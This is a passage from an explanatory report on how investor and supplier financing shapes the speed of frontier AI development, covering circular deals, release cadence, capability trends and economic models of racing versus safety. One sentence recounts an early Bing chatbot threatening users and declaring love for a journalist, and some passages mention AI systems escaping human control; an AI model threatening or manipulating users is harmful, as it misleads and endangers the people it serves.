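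Cloud companies that invest in Anthropic mainly get a large customer. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), $8 billion of it in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Google had invested about $33 billion by November, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend about six dollars with Amazon for every dollar Amazon invested, and nearly four with Google for every dollar Google invested. Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The cloud companies also resell Claude and keep a fee. Sales through their marketplaces made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

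The shares are also a hedge. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models compete with Anthropic's Claude, so if Google and Amazon lose customers to Claude, they still own part of Anthropic.

Some chip makers offer AI companies stock or credit to win orders. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. Broadcom lets Anthropic pay rent on chips with promissory notes, under an agreement that covers up to $42 billion. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years.

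### Nvidia and OpenAI, from letter of intent to lease guarantee

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer and the money comes back as orders. The best-known case began in September 2025, when Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent. Under the original plan, which has since changed a great deal, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The research firm New Street estimated that each $10 billion Nvidia invested would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments.

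The letter wasn't binding, and the full investment never happened. Nvidia instead took a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, which presumably includes the OpenAI stake.

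Nvidia then helped OpenAI rent a ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted Nvidia to back the project, which it agreed to do in August 2026. In return, Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier for the first half of the site. It also bought a stake in SB Energy for $1.5 billion, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*.

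The main payments between the companies now look like this:

| Who pays | Who receives | What for | How it appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion of shares | An investment for Nvidia and new capital for OpenAI, but revenue for neither |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | $1.5 billion of shares | An investment for Nvidia |
| Lenders | SB Energy | Construction | Debt for SB Energy |
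| OpenAI | SB Energy | Rent for 20 years | A cost for OpenAI and revenue for SB Energy |
| OpenAI or its financiers | Nvidia | Chips | Revenue for Nvidia |

Nvidia pays nothing under its guarantee unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. If either happens, SB Energy must look for another tenant at the same rent and, if it finds none, try to sell the site. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion, and that OpenAI has agreed to repay it. OpenAI probably couldn't do so if it were insolvent.

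The criticism that Nvidia is paying for its own sales explains only a small part of the deal, because its equity investment in OpenAI is small relative to those sales. Nvidia expects OpenAI's plans to bring it about $600 billion of revenue by 2030 if the Ohio campus expands, according to 李, in *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户*. Even if OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on chips, it would cover only 5% of those sales. The guarantee matters more because it brings in lenders who wouldn't otherwise trust OpenAI with so much money. In the contest model, it raises OpenAI's spending limit by far more than Nvidia has paid.

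### Would the money survive a downturn?

A supplier has a good reason to keep funding customers when other investors lose interest. Suppose Nvidia invests $30 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost Nvidia $10 billion to make. Nvidia gets the $30 billion back as revenue, so it has spent only $10 billion on its shares in the developer. It recovers that if the shares are worth a third of their purchase price.

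This assumes nobody else wants the chips. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell them to another customer for $30 billion, so the investment adds nothing to its sales. In a slump, when chips go unsold, the same investment creates a sale that wouldn't otherwise have happened. So Nvidia's motive to support developers should be strongest when ordinary investors are leaving.

But it would be less able to do so. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, calls Nvidia "double exposed" because a slowdown would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in AI companies. Lucent was similarly exposed in the telecoms boom of the 1990s because it had lent phone companies money to buy its equipment. When many of them failed in 2001, Lucent lost both the loans and the orders.

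A strategic investor may care less about the return on one stake, but its own shareholders still care about returns overall. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee was first reported at $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell 5% after the report, and within three weeks the company had cut the guarantee by more than half to address investors' concerns, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026).

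Cloud companies have a similar problem. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon's private holdings, chiefly Anthropic, gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026. Anthropic's rise in value also gave Anthropic itself a loss on paper, because the shares it owed to holders of its convertible notes and similar contracts were worth more. These and related changes accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year. Neither Amazon's gain nor Anthropic's loss involved much cash, but if Anthropic's value fell, Amazon would have to report losses just as its cloud customers were cutting back.

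Gulf funds look more dependable in an AI slump because their money comes mainly from oil and gas, and because they have made diplomatic commitments that would be embarrassing to drop. But governments can change their priorities quickly, and an oil-price crash would hurt these funds even if AI were doing well.

### When one investor backs several rivals

During its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked its investors not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI, Reuters reported. MGX invested in that round and had also invested in xAI by December. Nvidia now owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI after an October 2025 restructuring, agreed the next month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, according to Caproasia. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up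 to $50 billion in OpenAI.

Investors with equal stakes in two rival firms might want both to spend less, because they gain nothing when one beats the other. In the earlier two-firm contest for a prize of 100, each firm spends 25, which leaves a combined profit of 50. An investor with 10% of both firms gets 5. If both cut their spending to 10, the combined profit is 80 and the investor gets 8.

The answer changes if the investor also sells the two firms all their computing and keeps half of each dollar as profit. If the firms spend 25 each, the investor earns 5 from its shares and 25 from its sales, or 30 in total. If they spend 10 each, it earns 8 from its shares and 10 from its sales, or 18 in total, so it prefers the race.

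An investor that also supplies a developer gains from the developer's extra spending if it earns more from that spending as a supplier than it loses as a shareholder. Nvidia clearly does, since it owns only a few per cent of OpenAI and makes a large profit on every chip. It should want developers to spend more even when each one's extra spending only offsets its rivals'.

Amazon's position is less clear. It owns 14.6% of Anthropic, but its contract accounts for only about 12% of the purchases and leases Anthropic has committed to. If Anthropic's other spending is split the same way, each extra dollar Anthropic spends only to offset a rival's spending costs Amazon nearly 15 cents as a shareholder and brings it about 12 cents in sales, out of which it must still pay for electricity. A sovereign fund that sells nothing to developers has the strongest reason to want them all to limit their spending,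 unless it cares more about hosting their data centres.

### Control without votes

Few of these investors could order AI companies to stop racing each other. Anthropic (2026) confirmed that seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC) bought $26.0 billion of its shares privately alongside its stock-market listing in November. Not all of this was new money, because Google's purchase of about $10 billion partly fulfilled earlier promises, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

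They all received Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally no vote. It usually becomes voting stock if the holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. Amazon's and Google's stakes are also entirely Class N. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust that chooses most of the board.

Amazon seems content with a limited stake. It can convert its remaining notes only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic, and it chose not to waive that cap for the listing. Full conversion would have given it 23.6%. Amazon may want to avoid attention from competition regulators. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into partnerships like Amazon's with Anthropic when she ran the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November that such stakes create deep conflicts of interest.

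Investors without votes can still attach conditions to their money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Amazon releases some of its money as Anthropic takes more computing capacity, according to Rijo. The exact targets are blacked out in the published contracts. These conditions reward Anthropic for selling sooner and using more chips, but not for running longer safety tests. However, Anthropic has so much cash that it could probably afford to miss a target.

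Cloud providers may get more influence over AI labs from supplying computing than from owning shares. Anthropic warns that its cloud partners may put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in. These partners can also see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. PitchBook (2026) notes that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic would lose support both in raising capital and in selling its product. Anthropic limits this dependence by running Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI has accepted more dependence at the Ohio campus, half of which can use only Nvidia's chips.

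Outsiders can't assess many of these powers because the companies often disclose the terms poorly. The BIS raised this problem in its annual report, according to Quartz.

### When an investor changed the pace

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI provides the clearest cases. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft then got a seat as a non-voting observer, which it gave up in July 2024. Microsoft had influence because it could offer the staff everything they needed to continue their work elsewhere.

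Microsoft has also moved faster than OpenAI wanted. The New York Times reported that in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test. Early the next year, OpenAI warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training, according to The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft released it anyway, and the chatbot soon threatened users and declared its love for a journalist.

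But the partnership also slowed both companies. Until January 2025 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI's staff complained that it didn't supply enough computing power. The deal Microsoft made as an investor also kept it out of part of the race for years, despite its wealth. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, said in November 2025 that the contract had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train. The October restructuring removed that restriction, and within weeks Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence.

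Microsoft had agreed to these brakes for commercial reasons, to get access to OpenAI's models, rather than to allow more time for safety testing. They weakened as money became easier to raise. Once Oracle, SoftBank and others were willing to finance its data centres, OpenAI no longer had to accept a single supplier, and Microsoft had less reason to rely on a partner that was buying its computing elsewhere.

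## Release cadence and training-run scale, 2023–2026

If easier money sped up the race, developers should have released models more often and trained larger ones as their funding grew. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did release models more often, with seven flagship models between them in 2024, 16 in 2025 and at least 16 more by late November 2026.

A flagship here is a model that its developer launched under a new name or number as its best general-purpose model. Cheaper models, slower "Pro" modes, coding models and upgrades that kept an old name don't count. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI, whose data run to August 2026. Where Epoch lists a later version of a model, the table gives the launch month instead.

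| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from March) | GPT-4 (Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov) | Claude (Mar), Claude 2 (Jul), Claude 2.1 (Nov) | PaLM 2 (May), Gemini 1.0 (Dec) | Grok 1 (Nov) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (Sep) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May) | Grok 1.5 (May), Grok 2 (Aug) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb), o3 (Apr), GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep), Opus 4.5 (Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb), 2.5 Pro (Mar), 3 Pro (Nov) | Grok 3 (Feb), Grok 4 (Jul), Grok 4.1 (Nov) |
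| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar), GPT-5.5 (Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul), GPT-6 Astra (by Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov) | Opus 4.6 (Feb), Opus 4.7 (Apr), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (Jun), Fable 5.2 (Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (Oct) | Grok 4.20 (Feb), Grok 4.3 (Apr), Grok 4.5 (Jul), Grok 4.6 (Aug) |

Some of these choices are arguable. The list includes GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's earlier o1 was more capable, and excludes Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic already sold the stronger Fable 5. Reversing either choice would change a median by less than half a month.

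The next table gives the median number of months between flagship releases, with each gap counted in the year it ended. The last row repeats Crunchbase's totals for private AI funding.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.2 | about 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Google | 6.9 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| xAI | – | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 (to August) |
| All four | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 | about 2.4 |
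| Private AI funding | $65 billion | $114 billion | $211 billion | about $385 billion (January–June) |

Funding rose and the overall gap shrank every year. But that is only four data points, and anything else that grew steadily over the period, such as the number of people using AI, would fit just as well.

All three developers that rely on investors shortened the gaps between their releases, while Google, which pays for its models out of profits, didn't clearly do so. This is only weak evidence for the accelerant explanation, because Google's median for each year is based on just one to three gaps. Counting Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model that was briefly Google's best, would cut the 2025 median from 7.6 months to 1.8.

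### How much the models improved

Suppose a developer's models improve by 12 points a year on some test. It could release one model that year that is 12 points better, or four that are each 3 points better than the last. With four releases it would seem to be moving four times as fast, but its models would improve at the same rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps separate the two. It combines many tests into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored more than four points higher but kept the old name. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, got a new version number for a gain of about one point, well within the index's margin of error.

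Some of the faster cadence therefore reflects smaller steps between releases, but capability has also grown faster. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among conventional models from March 2023, and by about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In an earlier analysis, Epoch estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. It noted that this change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts.

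The timing weakens the case that mega-rounds caused the speed-up, which began before OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 and the far larger rounds of 2026. A new training method seems to explain much of the speed-up. Afterwards the best score followed a nearly straight line until the summer of 2026, even though annual funding had multiplied.

That trend may now be getting steeper. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, compared with about 168 on the earlier trend and about 174 at the top of Epoch's 90% prediction range. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change, published on 4 November, in how it calculates the index, so some of the difference may come from the new method.

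Developers have multiplied their computing power every year to keep adding roughly the same number of points. On a fixed budget, the line might have flattened, so a straight line doesn't show that the extra money was wasted, either.

### Training runs and their cost

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown steadily since 2020, by about fivefold a year, which means it doubles roughly every five months. It was already growing at this rate well before the funding boom began.

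Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. The cost of a training run has risen about 3.5 times a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year since 2023. The product, a little over five, matches the yearly growth in training compute. With flat budgets, compute per run would have grown only about 1.5 times a year. At the trend rate, if a frontier training run cost $100 million in 2023, one in 2026 would cost over $4 billion.

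Abundant capital doesn't seem to have made training runs grow faster, but it probably kept their growth from slowing. OpenAI could pay for its early models with a few billion dollars from Microsoft, but it couldn't have kept scaling at the same rate for long without much larger sums.

The trend is less reliable for recent models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much computation went into GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. As of July 2026, Epoch listed xAI's year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Larger runs have probably taken place since.

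Until GPT-5, OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five months after its record funding round, so its best-funded model to that point did not use the most training compute. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs because the company kept adding computing capacity.

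### Most research computing goes to experiments

The final training runs for released models use a small part of a developer's research computing. Epoch AI estimates the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year, so its final runs cost roughly $480 million. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and other research.

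Serving customers also takes a large share of computing spending. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for users, according to Epoch AI's breakdown.

This makes training-run scale a weaker measure of racing. A developer that doubles its budget might run twice as many experiments and leave the size of its largest run unchanged. Outsiders would see no difference until the results reached a product.

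The experiments matter a great deal for progress because they lead to better software. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a sixth each year. Combined with a fivefold annual increase in computation, this is equivalent to using about 30 times as much computation each year with unchanged methods. Money pays for both the experiments and the added computation, though researchers can also find better methods cheaply or copy a rival's.

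### Whether funding leads or follows

Anthropic's recent expansion is a clear case of funding arriving before revenue growth. In November 2025 the company announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it assembled in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Lenders accepted $4.5 billion of the chip debt at 8.5% interest without a guarantee from the supplier, Broadcom.

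The computing power comes even later. The lenders release the money for chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to pay out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Much of this borrowing therefore contributes little to Anthropic's 2026 releases, and comparing funding with releases in the same year can mislead.

In other cases money follows success. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company raised its two largest private rounds during that growth, so investors were responding to results as well as expectations. Investors also don't always reward speed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on computing had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline.

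Chip supply has not kept pace with private funding. Epoch found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth in private funding sped up over the same period. The shortages the BIS reported are part of the reason for the gap. Higher chip prices can't fully explain it, because performance per dollar kept improving.

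Still, individual developers can use money to get a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's computing spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI says the two companies' revenue and funding have let them outpace the rest of the industry. This is probably the strongest sign in these data that capital speeds up particular developers. But once the two companies use most of the world's AI chips, they can grow only as fast as the chip makers do.

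Epoch concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be Anthropic's next obstacle. In the contest model's terms, Anthropic's spending limit had risen above what it could usefully spend right away.

### Google compared with investor-funded developers

Each developer's best ECI score by a given date is a fairer comparison than release gaps, since it doesn't depend on model names or small updates. The scores below are from Epoch AI and are rounded to whole points.

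| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126 | 143 | 155 | 162 |
| Anthropic | 121 | 134 | 150 | 162 |
| Google | 117 | 135 | 153 | 157 |
| xAI | – | 131 | 147 | 156 |

Google gained about 18 points in 2024 and another 18 in 2025, more than any of the others. It started from behind, which makes fast gains easier, but by November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model. A company can evidently keep up with venture-funded rivals without venture funding.

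Between the end of 2025 and 13 August 2026, however, Google gained only about four points, while Anthropic gained more than twelve. Epoch AI's very uncertain estimates suggest that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI and considerably more than Anthropic. But DeepMind had to compete for chips with Google's cloud business, which rents them to customers, including Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that the cloud business had won that contest. Instead of venture investors, a developer inside a profitable company has to persuade executives who could earn money by renting out the same chips.

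SemiAnalysis also thought Gemini had passed its peak, but that forecast proved wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google's new model, then open only to selected users, had matched GPT-6 Astra on the testing company's own index. It scored 53, against 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro seven months earlier. The forecasting company FutureSearch had expected Gemini 4 in June 2027, but Google made it generally available on 13 October 2026.

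The Decoder, a news site, reported that Alphabet had raised its 2026 capex forecast to $195–205 billion and still saw demand growing faster than its investment. Pichai had said that the next major improvement in Gemini depended on much larger base models. In August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu were taking new roles. Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind.

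Meta, the other company that long paid for AI from profits, had an even less steady record. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, well behind the leaders, and its next model on the index, Muse Spark, scored 153 a year later. Two updates followed by August. That month, xAI was six points behind OpenAI and Anthropic, although its parent, SpaceX, owns the largest known AI data centre. Ample funding and the largest data centre have not guaranteed fast development.

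### Why gaps can shrink without harder racing

Developers make a model in two main stages. Pre-training, usually the longer one, produces a base model from a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A developer can repeat post-training several times on the same base model and give each result a new version number.

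Many recent flagships probably came about this way. The time that frontier models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the gaps between flagships have shrunk. A company that releases a flagship every two months can't fit a full run of many months into each gap, so it must be overlapping its runs, reusing base models, or both. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, with different trade-offs between speed and depth. The number of models released in those five weeks is a poor measure of how much new training Google did.

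Customer demand is another reason to release models often. Businesses that pay by usage may spend more as soon as a model can do more of their work, so even a monopolist would lose income by holding back a finished improvement. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. With demand growing at that rate, frequent releases would make sense even without a race.

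Rivalry does affect some release dates, though. SemiAnalysis recalled that Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days later, four weeks after GPT-5.1. It must have been working on GPT-5.2 already, so the code red can only have sped up the last stages. Google was funded by advertising, and Altman was reacting to a better model, much as he had when DeepSeek released R1.

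### AI that helps to build AI

Developers might also release models faster because AI now does some of the work. But in October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score on its internal capability index to more computing and investment in its organisation. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

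Six weeks later Kavukcuoglu gave AI much more credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug the next models under human oversight.

Both accounts can be true, because AI may save researchers a lot of time on coding and debugging while the whole project still waits for chips, long experiments or human decisions. If coding takes up 30% of a six-month project and AI makes it three times as fast, the project takes 4.8 months, which is a useful saving but far from a threefold speed-up. Another difference is that Google's report dealt with Argon, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after three more Gemini 4 models had come out. Their purposes also differed, since a safety report has to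 address whether AI research is moving beyond human control, while an interview about a successful product is a good place to advertise progress.

If Google's first account is right, money explains a good part of its recovery, since a rich parent company can pay for computing and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu's is right, Google might have released its later models sooner even on the same budget. However, AI help also uses computing power, because the agents run on the same scarce chips as everything else.

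Outsiders have had trouble measuring this effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to internal evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

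## Models and experiments on speed versus safety

A developer that releases AI models more often isn't necessarily taking more risk, since a rich one could pay for faster research and longer testing at the same time. A few theoretical models of AI races examine whether competition allows a developer to do both. Unlike the firms in the earlier investment contest, developers in these race models also choose how careful to be, or how fast to go while safety research catches up.

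### Why a small lead is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the resulting disaster leaves every team with nothing.

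A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and picks safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It is content to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader picks

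`s = Δ / e` (or full safety, if Δ is at least e)

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.5, and enmity is 0.6. The lead is 0.3, so the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.5. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.32 from losing.

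*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model and counts money, along with talent, as part of a team's capability. Suppose new funding adds 0.2 to a team's capability. If the leader gets it, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. If the runner-up gets it, the risk rises to 83%. If both get it, the risk stays at 50%, because it depends only on the gap between the teams' capabilities.

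On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap between the top two developers shrank from about eight points at the end of 2024 to almost nothing by August 2026. If outside money helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, it made the race closer, which this model treats as more dangerous.

Extra teams usually add to the danger because they narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and some maximum μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). With μ and e both equal to 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. One exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins a race against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk in this case is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

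Bova and colleagues study reducing enmity by having developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If developers pledge half and value those causes as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves. In the example, it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can then choose full safety. Google's stake in Anthropic presumably has a similar effect.

### When cheaper computing buys safety

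The teams in that model can't buy anything. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster depend on both uses of computing:

`performance = B · (computing for performance)^β`

`odds of avoiding a disaster = A · (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ`

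A and B measure the developer's productivity. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves.

If the developers are all alike, cheaper computing makes the race safer when α is larger than θ times β, and more dangerous when α is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 4 to 1, and computing becomes so cheap that developers use four times as much for both safety and performance. If performance doesn't affect safety (θ = 0), the odds improve to 8 to 1. If θ is 1, they stay at 4 to 1. If θ is 2, they fall to 2 to 1.

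So a lot depends on θ, which Jensen and colleagues vary rather than measure. It may be low for products like self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that crashed. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment in which chatbots' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. This is somewhat reassuring about rude or harmful answers, but θ could be much higher for AI systems that could escape human control.

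Cheap capital has the same effect as cheap chips because both lower the cost of computing. Investors can also lower that cost for only one developer, as cloud companies often do. In the model, a huge subsidy of this kind makes the race very safe, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its computing on safety instead of performance. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, because the developer is still competing and performance may grow faster than safety.

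Subsidising the more cautious developer isn't always safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious one is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two are closer in attitude, or differ only in how much they fear a disaster, the subsidy can backfire because the less cautious rival cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for it. An investor who backs a developer because it seems careful may be making the race less safe.

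Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them in general. They also fixed the number of developers, so cheap computing can't attract new ones in their model.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Gan estimates how much faster three competing labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs learn about safety as time passes, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

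The fall in cumulative hazard that a racing lab demands for a month's delay, 8.3 points in the three-lab example, has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because a payoff that comes later is worth less.
- The shared hazard adds 0.50 points. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each lab ignores the two-thirds of the harm that falls on the others.
- The contest adds 7.5 points, because a lab that waits is less likely to win a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

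The table shows what happens when Gan removes the shared-hazard problem, the contest or both.

| | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the harm they add | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
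| One rule for all labs | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, this closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes it second, after the labs count all the harm they add, it closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the ignored harm multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm is three times as willing to take risks for any given prize.

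These percentages are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing on capability research, then set the contest's strength to produce that result. The contest's 7.5 points are therefore whatever the other two parts don't account for. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger problem.

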